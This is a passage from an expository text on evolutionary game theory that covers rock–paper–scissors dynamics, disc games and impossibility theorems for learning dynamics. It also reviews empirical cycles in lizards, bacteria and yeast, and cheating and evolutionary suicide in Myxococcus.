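$$\frac{\ln x_R(T) - \ln x_R(0)}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (x_S - x_P)\,dt$$

On a closed loop, $x_R$ never gets close to zero, so the left side goes to zero as $T$ grows. Scissors and paper must therefore be equally common on average. The same argument for the other types gives each an average share of one third, whatever the starting mix. When $b$ is above 1, the argument fails because the shares do approach zero. Each new period of dominance then lasts long enough to shift the average, so the average never settles.

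Many results about learning in games concern only such averages. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it earns at least as much as the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that when such learners play a two-player zero-sum game, their time-averaged play approaches Nash equilibrium. In other games, it approaches a much larger set, which can consist entirely of strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. In rock–paper–scissors, the replicator equation cycles but still satisfies the no-regret condition, because every fixed move would also have averaged a payoff of zero.

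Whether an average is good enough depends on its use. The designer of a game-playing program can get the average strategy by saving every version and choosing one at random for each match, but an animal has to compete in the population that exists during its lifetime.

### Separate generations drift outward

The closed loops depend on time being continuous. Suppose instead that the population reproduces in separate generations, that $b = 1$, and that each individual's fitness is 1 plus its payoff. In the population with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the three shares are multiplied by 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8, becoming 45%, 39% and 16%. Their product is multiplied by $0.9 \times 1.3 \times 0.8 = 0.936$, so it falls by 6.4%.

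In every uneven mix, the three multipliers are unequal positive numbers that average 1, so their product is below 1. The population therefore moves outward, and relative entropy increases every generation. Smaller steps slow this movement but don't stop it. A biologist who saw the cycles widen could not infer that a loss lowers fitness by more than a win raises it, because separate generations also widen the cycles.

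### Disc games: selection as an oscillator

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues propose replacing the picture of a hill with a picture of a disc. They wanted to describe competitors by coordinates that make the best direction of improvement as simple as possible. This direction can be the same against every opponent only if each competitor has a fixed rating and every payoff is the difference between two ratings. Rock–paper–scissors has no such ratings. But almost any symmetric two-player zero-sum game has coordinates in which the best direction depends only on the opponent.

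These coordinates break the game into copies of a disc game. In a disc game, each competitor is a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in the plane, and its payoff against $(y_1', y_2')$ is

$$y_1y_2' - y_2y_1'$$

This is twice the area of the triangle formed by the two competitors and the origin, with a sign that depends on which is further clockwise. A competitor beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, and among opponents at the same distance from the origin, it has the largest advantage over one a quarter turn counterclockwise. Zero-sum rock–paper–scissors is a single disc game, with the three moves at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin. If all the competitors lie on one side of the origin, there are no cycles among them, and if they lie on a straight line, their advantages are differences in ratings.

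More complicated games are sums of disc games, each with its own pair of coordinates. The sum is exact for any game with finitely many strategies and for many games with a continuous range of them. For most other games, the sum is an approximation, which can be made as close as needed by adding more disc games.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In this picture, if the agent always moves in the direction that would most improve its payoff against its current self, it circles the origin clockwise at a constant speed. It can always beat the version from a moment ago, but after a full turn it is the same agent as before. If it trains against the average of all its past versions instead, it spirals outward. Some other training methods damp these cycles.

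The replicator equation changes the shares of fixed types instead of moving the types themselves, but it produces a similar motion. With a single disc, one can write the share of a type located at $(y_1, y_2)$ as

$$x(t) = x(0)\,e^{\theta_1(t)\,y_1 + \theta_2(t)\,y_2}$$

The same two numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, describe the whole population, however many types it has. They change according to the population's average position $(\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2)$:

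$$\dot{\theta}_1 = \bar{y}_2, \qquad \dot{\theta}_2 = -\bar{y}_1$$

The two numbers behave like the position and momentum of a frictionless pendulum, with total population size in place of energy. If a game has several discs, each has its own pair of numbers. The pairs influence each other through the population's average position, so the population is a system of coupled oscillators. When some equilibrium contains every type, the oscillations are recurrent. Otherwise, the paired numbers grow without limit as some types die out.

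The result covers only symmetric two-player games that are zero-sum, or that become zero-sum after subtracting a constant from every payoff. It does not cover rock–paper–scissors with $b = 0.9$, where the oscillations shrink over time.

### Could another rule always reach equilibrium?

The replicator equation fails to settle in zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, and every rule in a broader class fails to converge to Nash equilibrium in at least one game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove this in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* for smooth rules in which players adjust continuously in response to everyone's current strategies and their own payoffs, but not to other players' payoffs. They call such rules uncoupled, and they do not assume that players try to do better. The result holds even if only games with a single equilibrium are considered. Convergence here means that the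 population reaches the equilibrium from every starting point and that small deviations from it die away exponentially.

One of their proofs uses a game in which each of three players chooses between two moves and wants to differ from the next player (the third wants to differ from the first). At the only equilibrium, everyone plays each move half the time. Changing the third player's payoffs slightly shifts the equilibrium so that the first player uses one move, say, 52% of the time, while the others still use each move half the time. A convergent rule must keep the first player's frequencies unchanged at this new equilibrium.

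But the first player doesn't know the third player's payoffs, so the rule must also leave the first player at rest at 52% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. The rule therefore doesn't pull the first player back toward 50%, and the same is true of the other two players. If the equilibrium were stable, a cloud of starting points around it would have to shrink, but its rate of shrinking is the sum of these three pulls, which is zero, so the equilibrium can't be stable.

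The theorem still allows some uncoupled rules to converge in all two-player zero-sum games, and others in all two-player potential games. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in fixed moves whenever one exists.

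Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction on information. Their theorem covers every continuous rule without randomness or memory, even one that uses everyone's payoffs. They study a variant of rock–paper–scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. They show that no rule can make these equilibria exactly the states to which the system can keep returning if arbitrarily small nudges are allowed, because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies does not. A rubber disc can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing for much the same reason.

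Games with such a loop of equilibria are exceptional, and Milionis and colleagues show that in almost all games a suitable rule exists. The rule moves players directly toward an equilibrium chosen in advance. They also prove an impossibility result for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. The result covers a range of games that are not exceptional, and it holds when that amount is at most about 0.09, with payoffs running from 0 to 1. However, it rules out only a system whose recurrent states are exactly all the approximate equilibria. In almost all of these games, players can still converge to an exact equilibrium.

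Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that if every path only has to end at some equilibrium, a rule that heads straight for one works in every game. But this rule requires finding an equilibrium first, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. They conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps converges in every game, unless equilibria are themselves easy to compute. This remains open, partly because such a rule might take an enormous number of steps.

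They prove that a rule of this kind could not also have an easily computed Lyapunov function, unless two classes of computational problems, PPAD and CLS, turn out to be the same. For the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium, the remaining distance is a Lyapunov function, but nobody can calculate that distance without first finding the equilibrium.

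## Lizards, bacteria and yeast in which no type is best

The side-blotched lizard was the first animal in which biologists found rock–paper–scissors competition. Males of this small species, which lives in the United States and Mexico, come in three types with different throat colours. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males look like females and hold no territory, but sneak onto other males' territories to mate. Orange males can take females from blue neighbours, but yellow males do well in the large territories of orange males. Yellow males do worse around blue males, which keep a closer watch.

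### Six years on a sandstone outcrop

Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, found that the shares of the three types of male lizard oscillated over six years. Each type could invade a population of one other type when rare, but could not keep out the third when common. They studied the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California, where they marked the adults and mapped their home ranges from daily sightings, including 3,466 in 1994. They measured a male's success by the number of females that lived only on his range, plus his share of the females whose ranges overlapped with those of several males. Hilbe (2025) reproduces their measurements in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*.

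Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours fit this order. In 1992, a blue male lost 0.11 females for each orange neighbour, while a yellow male gained 0.77. In 1993, an orange male gained 1.10 females for each blue neighbour, but blue males were by then so scarce that the average orange male had only 0.09 blue neighbours. By 1995, the average orange male had 2.25 yellow neighbours and lost 0.55 females for each.

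These takeovers could do little to raise the males' average success. Each female counted only once in total, even if several males shared her, so the average could not exceed the number of females per male, which was about 2.1 in 1991 and 1.2 in 1994. Within that limit, a male that gained a female took her from another male.

Six years also covers only a little more than one cycle, so this record alone is weak evidence that the cycle repeats.

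### Three seeded populations

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, had a much longer record, with annual counts from 1990 to 2013, and also ran an experiment. In 1999 they stocked three other outcrops with young from laboratory crosses. Assuming that throat colour came from three variants of one gene, they made a different variant the most common on each outcrop. Orange started at 52% on one, blue at 44% on another and yellow at 56% on the third.

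They then looked for the payoffs that best explained the yearly changes in all four populations, using the version of the replicator equation for separate generations. Fitness here includes anything that changes the colours' shares from one year to the next, such as the survival of young males as well as mating.

The estimates confirmed the circle, with yellow doing best against orange, blue against yellow, and orange against blue. But each colour did worst among its own kind, whereas earlier estimates based on mating success had ranked a colour's payoff against itself between its win and its loss. This corresponds to a negative $b$ in the rock–paper–scissors game of the previous section, so a loss is better than a tie.

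In a run of years with average weather and crowding, the estimated payoffs would bring the population to about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. This would take at most five to eight years, even if one colour started near 80%.

An undisturbed population would therefore soon stop cycling, but the real ones kept oscillating, with a period of four to five years. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to summer heat and population density, which alter the payoffs and so move the resting point every year, before the population can settle there. In many years, one colour is absent at the resting point. Shared weather would also explain why all four populations were roughly in step within ten years, although the three seeded ones started far out of step with the original.

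The estimates can't show whether average fitness rose or fell. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the predicted share of each type, so the shares alone don't show how many offspring the lizards left.

### Two gene variants instead of three

Nobody had found the gene for throat colour when these studies appeared. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found a single region associated with colour, next to a gene called SPR. This gene encodes an enzyme that helps make both an orange pigment and a substance the body needs to produce dopamine, serotonin and adrenaline. One gene could therefore affect both colour and behaviour.

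The region has two very different variants, O and B. Corl and colleagues also tested 20 yellow males, half of which had a blue patch at the base of the throat.

| Throat colour | Two copies of B | One of each | Two copies of O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Blue | 9 | 33 | 3 |
| Yellow with a blue patch | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| All yellow | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Orange males have two copies of O, and a single copy of B prevents an orange throat. The three blue males without B may have been recorded incorrectly, since every blue male with a photograph had a copy. Yellow males mostly have the same variants as blue ones. All-yellow males are the less common kind in the field, so Corl and colleagues estimate that about 91% of yellow males carry B. The four yellow males without it were unusually small and may have been temporarily yellow before changing to another colour.

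No third variant distinguishes yellow males, and a search of the rest of the genome found no other gene that does. Corl and colleagues propose that yellow arises by phenotypic plasticity, meaning that the same genes produce different forms in different circumstances. In their account, a male with B turns blue if he wins a territory, and turns yellow and sneaks if he doesn't. Biologists had already seen some yellow males turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory became free.

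Fourteen years of field counts support this account. The numbers of blue and yellow males rose and fell together ($p = 0.032$), as expected if they share a variant, and both became rarer when orange males became more common. If each colour had its own variant, a rise in one colour would tend to lower both of the others.

Corl and colleagues list three earlier studies that used the wrong genetic model: the 1996 report, a 2001 paper by Sinervo, and the 2017 estimates. Much of the fieldwork remains valid, including the yearly counts of males by colour, the oscillations, and the measurements of which males lose females to which neighbours. The payoffs in the new model come from field studies of territories and paternity.

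The 2017 payoffs are harder to defend. Friedman and colleagues inferred each male's supposed variants from his throat colours, but 36 of the 45 blue males in the genetic study carried at least one copy of O. The resting point of 38%, 40% and 22% gives the shares of the three supposed variants, one of which doesn't exist. Their explanation for yellow's absence from many cooler regions, that the yellow variant had died out there at least seven times, has the same problem. Sinervo and Lively's estimate that throat colour is 96% heritable is also hard to reconcile with males that turn yellow because they lack a territory.

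The inward pull may well persist in some form, because the new model also settles at a stable mix over a wide range of settings. If too few males turn yellow, however, O takes over.

Each colour still beats one rival and loses to the other, but selection now acts on only two variants, and the success of B is an average over blue and yellow males. This makes the cycles harder to explain, because a population with only two types can't cycle if their shares change smoothly. But a lizard generation lasts about a year, so the share of O can overshoot its equilibrium and then overshoot again on the way back. Only some versions of Corl and colleagues' model cycle. In one that does, males respond to the frequency of orange but too many turn blue, and a cycle takes six generations. That is close to the five years seen in nature, whereas a cycle in the three-variant model takes 44 generations.

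Plasticity also helps all three colours persist. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the three-variant model lost a variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs. With two variants and a fixed 40% of B-carrying males turning yellow, the loss rate was 3%. When the males adjusted their colour optimally to the number of orange rivals, no run lost a variant.

It may also explain how such a game could start. If rock, paper and scissors each need their own gene variant, two mutations have to arrive in turn, and paper will eliminate rock before scissors appears. A single mutation can start the game if one genetic background already produces two of the strategies. The two strategies then don't have to be equally successful, as genetic types at a mixed equilibrium must be. Yellow males may do worse than blue ones indefinitely, because a male without a territory is still better off sneaking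 matings than not mating at all.

"No type is best" is true only of the types present. European wall lizards also had three colours, which had stayed in balance for about a million years. Uller (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, describes how a new white-throated form has upset that balance.

### Toxic bacteria on plates and in flasks

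Biologists can repeat experiments with bacteria many times and change one condition at a time. Some strains of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, make toxins called colicins that kill their close relatives. A producer carries genes for the toxin and for immunity to it, and a small fraction of producers burst open and release the toxin. Sensitive bacteria have no defence. Resistant bacteria have an altered surface protein that keeps the toxin out, but the normal protein also takes in nutrients, so they grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still grow faster than producers, because toxin production slows the producers' growth even more. Producers therefore displace sensitive bacteria, which displace resistant ones, which displace producers.

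In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale compared the three strains in pairs. Over a day in liquid, the resistant strain doubled 0.59 times as often as the sensitive strain and 1.91 times as often as the producer. The biologists then grew all three together in three environments, moving a sample to fresh food every 24 hours for a week, or about 66 generations.

| Environment | Daily transfer | Strains still detectable at the end |
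|---|---|---|
| Static plate | Press the plate on velvet, then press a fresh plate on the velvet, which keeps the spatial pattern | All three |
| Mixed plate | The same, but press the old plate several times at different angles | Resistant only |
| Flask | Move a drop of the shaken liquid | Resistant only |

In the flask, the toxin reached every sensitive cell and eliminated the sensitive strain within about a day. Only the sensitive strain can outgrow the resistant one, so the resistant strain then displaced the toxin producers within about five days. The mixed plate rules out the explanation that bacteria simply behave differently in liquid, because its bacteria grew on the same surface as those on the static plate and differed only in being scrambled daily.

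On the static plate, each strain grew in patches and could spread only at their edges. Photographs show producers advancing into sensitive patches and resistant bacteria advancing into producer patches. The sensitive and resistant strains look alike, so nobody could see the sensitive strain advance into resistant patches, but its numbers held up, which suggests that it did. Each strain soon lost newly taken patches to another, and none could eliminate the strain it displaced everywhere at once.

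Growing in patches also helps rare producers. In a well-mixed liquid, making the toxin puts a few producers at a disadvantage because it spreads too thinly to kill much, so producers have to be fairly common before they can displace sensitive bacteria. In a patch, the toxin stays near the cells that made it and clears space for them.

The experiment ended after a week because the sensitive strain had begun to produce resistant mutants. Evidence for longer coexistence comes from the biologists' simulation on a grid of 62,500 sites. When cells affected only their eight nearest neighbours, all three strains often survived for 10,000 rounds, each long enough for the average site to turn over once. Under the same settings, they never coexisted for long when every cell could affect every other. Even with local interaction, lasting coexistence failed to occur if the handicap that came with resistance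 was too large or too small.

### Three mice to a cage

Two of the three results on coexistence come from laboratory plates, which left open whether the game would also occur in an animal. In 2004, two Yale biologists tested this in 72 mice. They used an antibiotic to clear out the mice's own *E. coli* and related bacteria, gave each mouse one of the three strains, and housed the mice in groups of three, one per strain, where bacteria could pass between them. The producer strain made colicin E1 in half the cages and colicin E2 in the other half.

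In the E1 cages, the dominant strain in a mouse changed about 100 times or more over 12 weeks. Statistical tests supported all three expected replacements: producers replaced sensitive bacteria, resistant bacteria replaced producers, and sensitive bacteria replaced resistant ones. In the E2 cages, the sensitive strain disappeared too early for the biologists to test the third replacement. When they later put a mouse with sensitive bacteria into each all-resistant cage, the sensitive strain took over in 11 of 16 mice, a result just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.055$).

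The strains replaced one another in the expected cycle, but the mixture didn't last. By week seven, the E1 producers had vanished from all but two cages. A single strain dominated each mouse at any one time, so each mouse was in effect one patch. A cage therefore had only three patches, compared with at least 31 on a plate. With so few patches, one run of takeovers can eliminate a strain for good. Wild mice live in territorial groups of 5 to 100 with little movement between them, and all three kinds of bacteria persist in wild populations.

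### When the toxin spreads too far

A population can meet the conditions for rock–paper–scissors in every pairing and still not cycle. Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, grew the three strains for two weeks in one-millilitre 3D-printed chambers. Fresh medium flowed through constantly, as in a gut, and bacteria could form a film on the floor. The experiment used three media with different ratios of amino acids to glucose, each at two flow speeds, with five chambers per combination.

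Sensitive bacteria grew fastest and producers slowest in all three media. Fluid from a producer culture killed over 40% of sensitive cells in half an hour. But Kuhn and colleagues saw no clear cycles, and the strains did not seem to be settling into long-term coexistence.

Producers need amino acids to make the toxin, so the outcome depended on the medium. With plenty of amino acids, producers made up more than 80% of the population from the first day on. In the medium with the fewest, they never exceeded 10%, and the flow speed determined which of the other two strains dominated. Fast flow favoured sensitive bacteria because it washed the toxin away, and slow flow favoured resistant ones. In the slow chambers, the resistant strain kept gaining for several days after the producers had crashed, because their toxin was still there. Fitness in these chambers therefore depended on the past frequencies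 of the types as well as their current ones, and the replicator equation has no term for past frequencies.

Kuhn and colleagues modeled the toxin separately from the bacteria. The simulated cells never moved, so the population always had a spatial structure, but the strains still stopped coexisting when the toxin spread instantly. Toxin that kills sensitive cells all over the grid opens up space for resistant bacteria as much as for producers, and the resistant ones fill it faster. If the toxin hardly spreads, it doesn't clear enough space for the producers to expand. The strains coexisted for long periods only when the producers released the toxin, the toxin spread, and the flow removed it, all at moderate rates.

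Kuhn and colleagues think the toxin probably spread too fast in their chambers, perhaps because the bacterial films were too thin to hold it. That is plausible but not settled, because they took one sample a day from the whole chamber and could have missed fast cycles, or local ones that cancelled out. Two weeks may also have been too short, since they expect resistant bacteria would eventually have displaced the producers in the rich medium.

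Keeping the bacteria in place was enough in the plate experiment, but in general the harm they do to each other has to stay local too.

### Yeast that loses to its own ancestor

The lizards and bacteria competed with their contemporaries. It is a separate question whether a lineage can become worse than its ancestors through a series of changes that were each an improvement at the time. Biologists can test this only if they still have the ancestors. Yeast survives freezing, so a laboratory can revive an ancestor and let it compete with its descendants.

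Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied a population that had evolved for 1,000 generations in a rich sugar medium. They took a clone from the start (Early), one from generation 335 (Intermediate) and one from generation 1,000 (Late), and let them compete in pairs. Intermediate was 3.8% fitter than Early, and Late was 1.2% fitter than Intermediate. But Late often lost to Early, although it would have been 5% fitter if the two gains had simply added up.

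The reason was a "killer virus" that many yeasts carry and pass from mother cell to daughter cell. It makes a toxin that kills yeast, but it also makes its host immune. Early could kill and was immune. Intermediate could no longer kill but was still immune. Late had lost both abilities. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from Early, Late was 4.3% fitter than Early at every starting frequency.

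Late had thus become better at growing but had lost its immunity to the toxin. The loss did no harm until the experimenters brought Early back, because no cells in Late's population made the toxin any longer.

The virus also decayed through selection, but among viruses rather than yeast cells. A yeast cell contains about a hundred virus particles, which compete to be copied. Buskirk and colleagues made cells with a mixture of the original virus and a version that couldn't produce the toxin, and the lines descended from these cells all lost the ability to kill. The defective versions had no measurable effect on the yeast's growth when no vulnerable competitor was around. Meanwhile, mutations in the yeast's own genes that improved growth spread in the usual way. Each change was favoured, or at least harmless, among the viruses or yeast cells in which it arose, but yeast with both kinds of change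 could lose to their ancestor.

The three clones don't form a cycle like the one in rock–paper–scissors. Early beats Late only if it starts out common enough to produce a lot of toxin; otherwise Late wins. A few Early cells that got into a population of Late would therefore die out. Early could take over again only if someone added it in large numbers.

Lineages like this one seem to be rare, or at least rarely demonstrated. Buskirk and colleagues checked 142 populations descended from the same ancestor. By generation 1,000, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about 10% had also lost immunity. The last group are obvious candidates to lose to their ancestor, but Buskirk and colleagues ran the full set of competitions on only one lineage. They knew of no other example along a direct line of descent.

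Biologists had long cited a yeast experiment from 1983 as a case in which no type is best. The paper reported four successive takeovers in 245 generations, each by a descendant of the previous winner. But even the most beneficial mutation known under those conditions, with a fitness advantage of about 30%, would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size. Buskirk and colleagues conclude that the supposed ancestors and descendants were probably separate lineages living side by side, like the strains on a plate of *E. coli*.

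## Cheating bacteria and selection that can end in extinction

The yeast lineage that lost to its ancestor was never in danger, because the ancestor was stored in a freezer and not competing with it. In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, however, a type that spreads by natural selection can wipe out its whole population, including itself.

When food runs out, tens of thousands of *M. xanthus* cells exchange chemical signals and gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become round, hardy spores that can survive until food returns, while the rest die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells. A cell can respond to its neighbours' signals even if it makes none itself, which makes cheating possible. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2025) defines a cheat as a strain that makes unusually few spores on its own but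 makes more per starting cell than its cooperative partner when the two develop together.

A strain can meet the definition without having evolved in order to cheat. Two well-studied cheats came from an experiment described in *MyxoEE-1*, in which 12 populations grew for 1,000 generations in rich broth. The populations never starved, so selection no longer maintained their ability to build fruiting bodies, and that ability decayed. Cheating was a by-product that appeared only when researchers starved these strains alongside cooperators.

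### Five rounds of growth and starvation

In experiments published in 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed three different cheats with a cooperative strain, starting each at 1% of the population. According to their laboratory's account, *MyxoEE-2*, the mixtures went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar plates.

If a cheat always made ten times as many spores per cell as the cooperators, and both grew equally well in broth, its share would rise from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and then 99% over four cycles. By then hardly any cells would be making the signals that the cheat needs. In practice, the cheat's advantage isn't constant. Above some threshold frequency, cheats make fewer spores per cell than cooperators, so the outcome depends heavily on how many spores the whole group still produces when cheats reach that threshold.

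The three cheats had different fates. Some mixtures of cheats and cooperators lasted. In others, cheating caused a crash in which the cheat died out and the cooperators survived, as one might expect when only the cooperators can make spores unaided. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reported in 2006 that in most of the group's mixtures, the whole population died out.

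In one mixture, the cheat could hardly make spores without a cooperator and differed from its cooperative ancestor by 14 mutations. After this population crashed, unlike the others, it produced a descendant of the cheat that built fruiting bodies by itself and had more survivors than either original strain. The researchers named the descendant Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperator, and the cheat could not exploit it.

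A single further mutation turned Phoenix into a cooperator. As *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* explains, a small RNA molecule called Pxr keeps the bacteria from building fruiting bodies while they have food. In the cheat, Pxr kept blocking development even during starvation. The new mutation disabled Pxr without reversing any of the 14 earlier changes. But this was one lucky population, and a population about to disappear has few cells in which the right mutation could occur.

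### Lower fitness, fewer individuals, no individuals

Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) define a tragedy of the commons as competition that reduces the resource the competitors need and leaves every member of the group with lower fitness. Such a tragedy doesn't necessarily shrink the population, let alone drive it extinct. In the wheat field, seeds per plant fall from ten to six, but a farmer who sows the same number of seeds every year still has a full field.

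A population can also shrink without any lasting drop in average fitness. In a steady population, whether of 500 or 1,000, each individual replaces itself on average, so the average growth rate is zero. When a harmful trait spreads, the growth rate drops below zero and the population shrinks until crowding eases enough for the growth rate to return to zero.

Cheats in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, can have this effect. When protein is their only food, the bacteria release an enzyme that digests it outside the cell, and mutants that don't make the enzyme feed on the digested protein too. *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that in cultures of a standard laboratory strain, such mutants usually level off at 20–30% of the cells. In two of four strains adapted to cystic fibrosis, the mutants became much more common and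 the total yield of bacteria fell, but the cultures survived.

For a population to go extinct, its growth rate must stay negative even as its numbers fall. That can happen when individuals do worse because there are too few others around, which ecologists call an Allee effect. *M. xanthus* shows this effect because its cells form spores more efficiently at high density, so a crash can make the next round of starvation harder to survive.

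### Why extinction has to come suddenly

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection drives a viable population to extinction. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams described the process in models in 1994, and Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen later worked out some of the conditions for it. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, illustrate it with consumers that harvest a living resource. With their numbers, the densities of the resource, $N$, and the consumers, $C$, change as follows:

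$$\dot{N} = N\left(\frac{18N}{1+N} - 1 - 8N\right) - sCN$$

$$\dot{C} = C\,(0.9\,sN - 0.1 - 6C)$$

Here $s$ is how intensively each consumer harvests. The fraction in the first equation is the resource's birth rate, which drops toward zero when the resource is rare, so the resource has an Allee effect. Without consumers, it settles at a density of 1 if it starts above 0.125 and dies out if it starts below. The term $6C$ is the death rate from direct competition among consumers.

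A rare mutant that harvests at intensity $s'$ has the same resource and competitors as the rest of the population, which harvests at intensity $s$. When the population is steady, the mutant's growth rate (its invasion fitness) is therefore $0.9N(s'-s)$. This is positive whenever the mutant harvests more than the others, so selection always favours more harvesting.

| Harvesting intensity | Resource density | Consumer density |
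|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 4.29 or more | 0 | 0 |

More harvesting supports more consumers up to an intensity of about 3, and fewer beyond that, yet the consumers' average growth rate is zero in every row but the last. Eventually a tiny increase in harvesting eliminates both species. At an intensity of 4.28, the resource still has a stable density of 0.31 and a lower, unstable one from which it either recovers or collapses. As harvesting intensifies, these two densities meet and disappear, and the resource can then only decline.

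Gyllenberg and colleagues proved in 2002 that evolutionary suicide requires a jump of this kind. If the consumers instead dwindled smoothly to nothing as harvesting approached its limit, they would be so rare just short of the limit that a mutant would live in a practically empty habitat. A mutant beyond the limit could not grow even in an empty habitat, so it would die out and evolution would stop at the limit. With a jump, the residents are still numerous just before the limit, and such a mutant can grow in the conditions they maintain. In the population at 4.28, a mutant with an intensity of 4.4 grows at a rate of 0.033, although a population of only such mutants would destroy its food supply.

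The theorem does not account for chance. A bad winter may still wipe out a real population that has been declining smoothly, but in that case selection has only made the population vulnerable.

### Extinction without frequency dependence

Gyllenberg and Parvinen showed in 2001 that two steady states cannot collide in this way if selection follows an optimization principle, meaning that some function of the trait always increases. Parvinen and Dieckmann show that selection can still drive such populations to extinction.

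Without direct competition (the term $6C$) in the harvesting model, selection maximizes $s$. The population settles to a steady state only while $s$ is below about 0.222. Above that, the resource and the consumers rise and fall in cycles, which widen as harvesting intensifies. At about 0.2238 the cycle breaks down, and the resource falls too low to recover. A manager watching for a gradual decline would miss the danger, because the warning sign is a change in the fluctuations, which in this example appears when $s$ is less than 1% below the limit.

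Their second model has no frequency dependence at all. Each generation, the density $x_i$ of type $i$ becomes

$$s_i\,x_i\,N e^{-N}$$

where $N$ is now the total density of all types. The factor $N$ could represent the difficulty of finding a mate in a sparse population, and $e^{-N}$ is the effect of crowding. Both factors are the same for every type. A type with $s = 20$ therefore always gains about 5% per generation on a type with $s = 19$, whatever the mix and however crowded the habitat.

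Faster growth leads to larger overshoots. With $s = 19$, a density of 2 produces a density of 10.3 in the next generation, and crowding then cuts it to 0.069, just above the 0.056 this population needs to recover. With $s = 20$, the same starting density leads to 10.8 and then 0.047, which is below the 0.053 that the faster type needs, so the population shrinks to nothing. If $s$ is above about 19.63, the population eventually overshoots by too much to recover, while below that its density varies chaotically but never falls too low.

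This doesn't contradict the theorem that average fitness rises when fitnesses are constant. The types' relative fitnesses are constant here, and the fitter type does spread. The replicator equation tracks only each type's share of the population, so it would show steady improvement until extinction.

### Why there is still life

Nobody knows how often species destroy themselves this way. An enormous number of species have gone extinct, but it is hard to tell from fossils whether selection was the cause. Living species are a biased sample because they exclude any that selection drove extinct, so the lack of a clear case among them is only weak evidence that the process is rare.

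There are better reasons to doubt that it is common. In both models, the trait that selection increases has no drawback for its bearer. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that if harvesting or fast growth had a drawback, evolution could stop before the limit. Other traits can also evolve in response, and separate local populations can keep a species alive when one of them collapses. A crash on a single agar plate is evidence that a population can destroy itself, but it is much weaker evidence that a species living in soil all over the world could die out this way.

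Cheating also occurs in nature. Natural fruiting bodies contain strains with severe defects, and some of these cheat on their neighbours, according to *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution*. But cheats are not necessarily the cause when a mixed population dies out. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) paired nine wild strains that could all make spores well by themselves. In most pairings each strain harmed the other, and some populations went extinct.

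### What holds cheats back

Cheats gain less if cooperators mostly help each other. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if $rb > c$, where $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, $c$ is the cost to the helper, and $r$ is their relatedness, or roughly how much more likely than chance they are to share the gene for helping. In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, helpers would spread if $r$ were above one third. If every fruiting body grew from a single cell, $r$ would be close to 1, and cheats would share fruiting bodies only with other cheats. One of the signals that *M. xanthus* needs also restricts cheating because it works only at short range, as Hoang, Franklin and colleagues report in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*.

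Small founding groups should raise relatedness. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) took *M. xanthus* through ten cycles of growth, starvation, germination and feeding on other bacteria, passing on either 1% or 15% of the cells each time. They examined one population from each treatment in detail. In the 1% population, all the clones made spores about as well as the ancestor. The 15% population contained both good and poor spore-makers. When the researchers mixed one of each, the poor one made more spores than it did alone and the good one made fewer.

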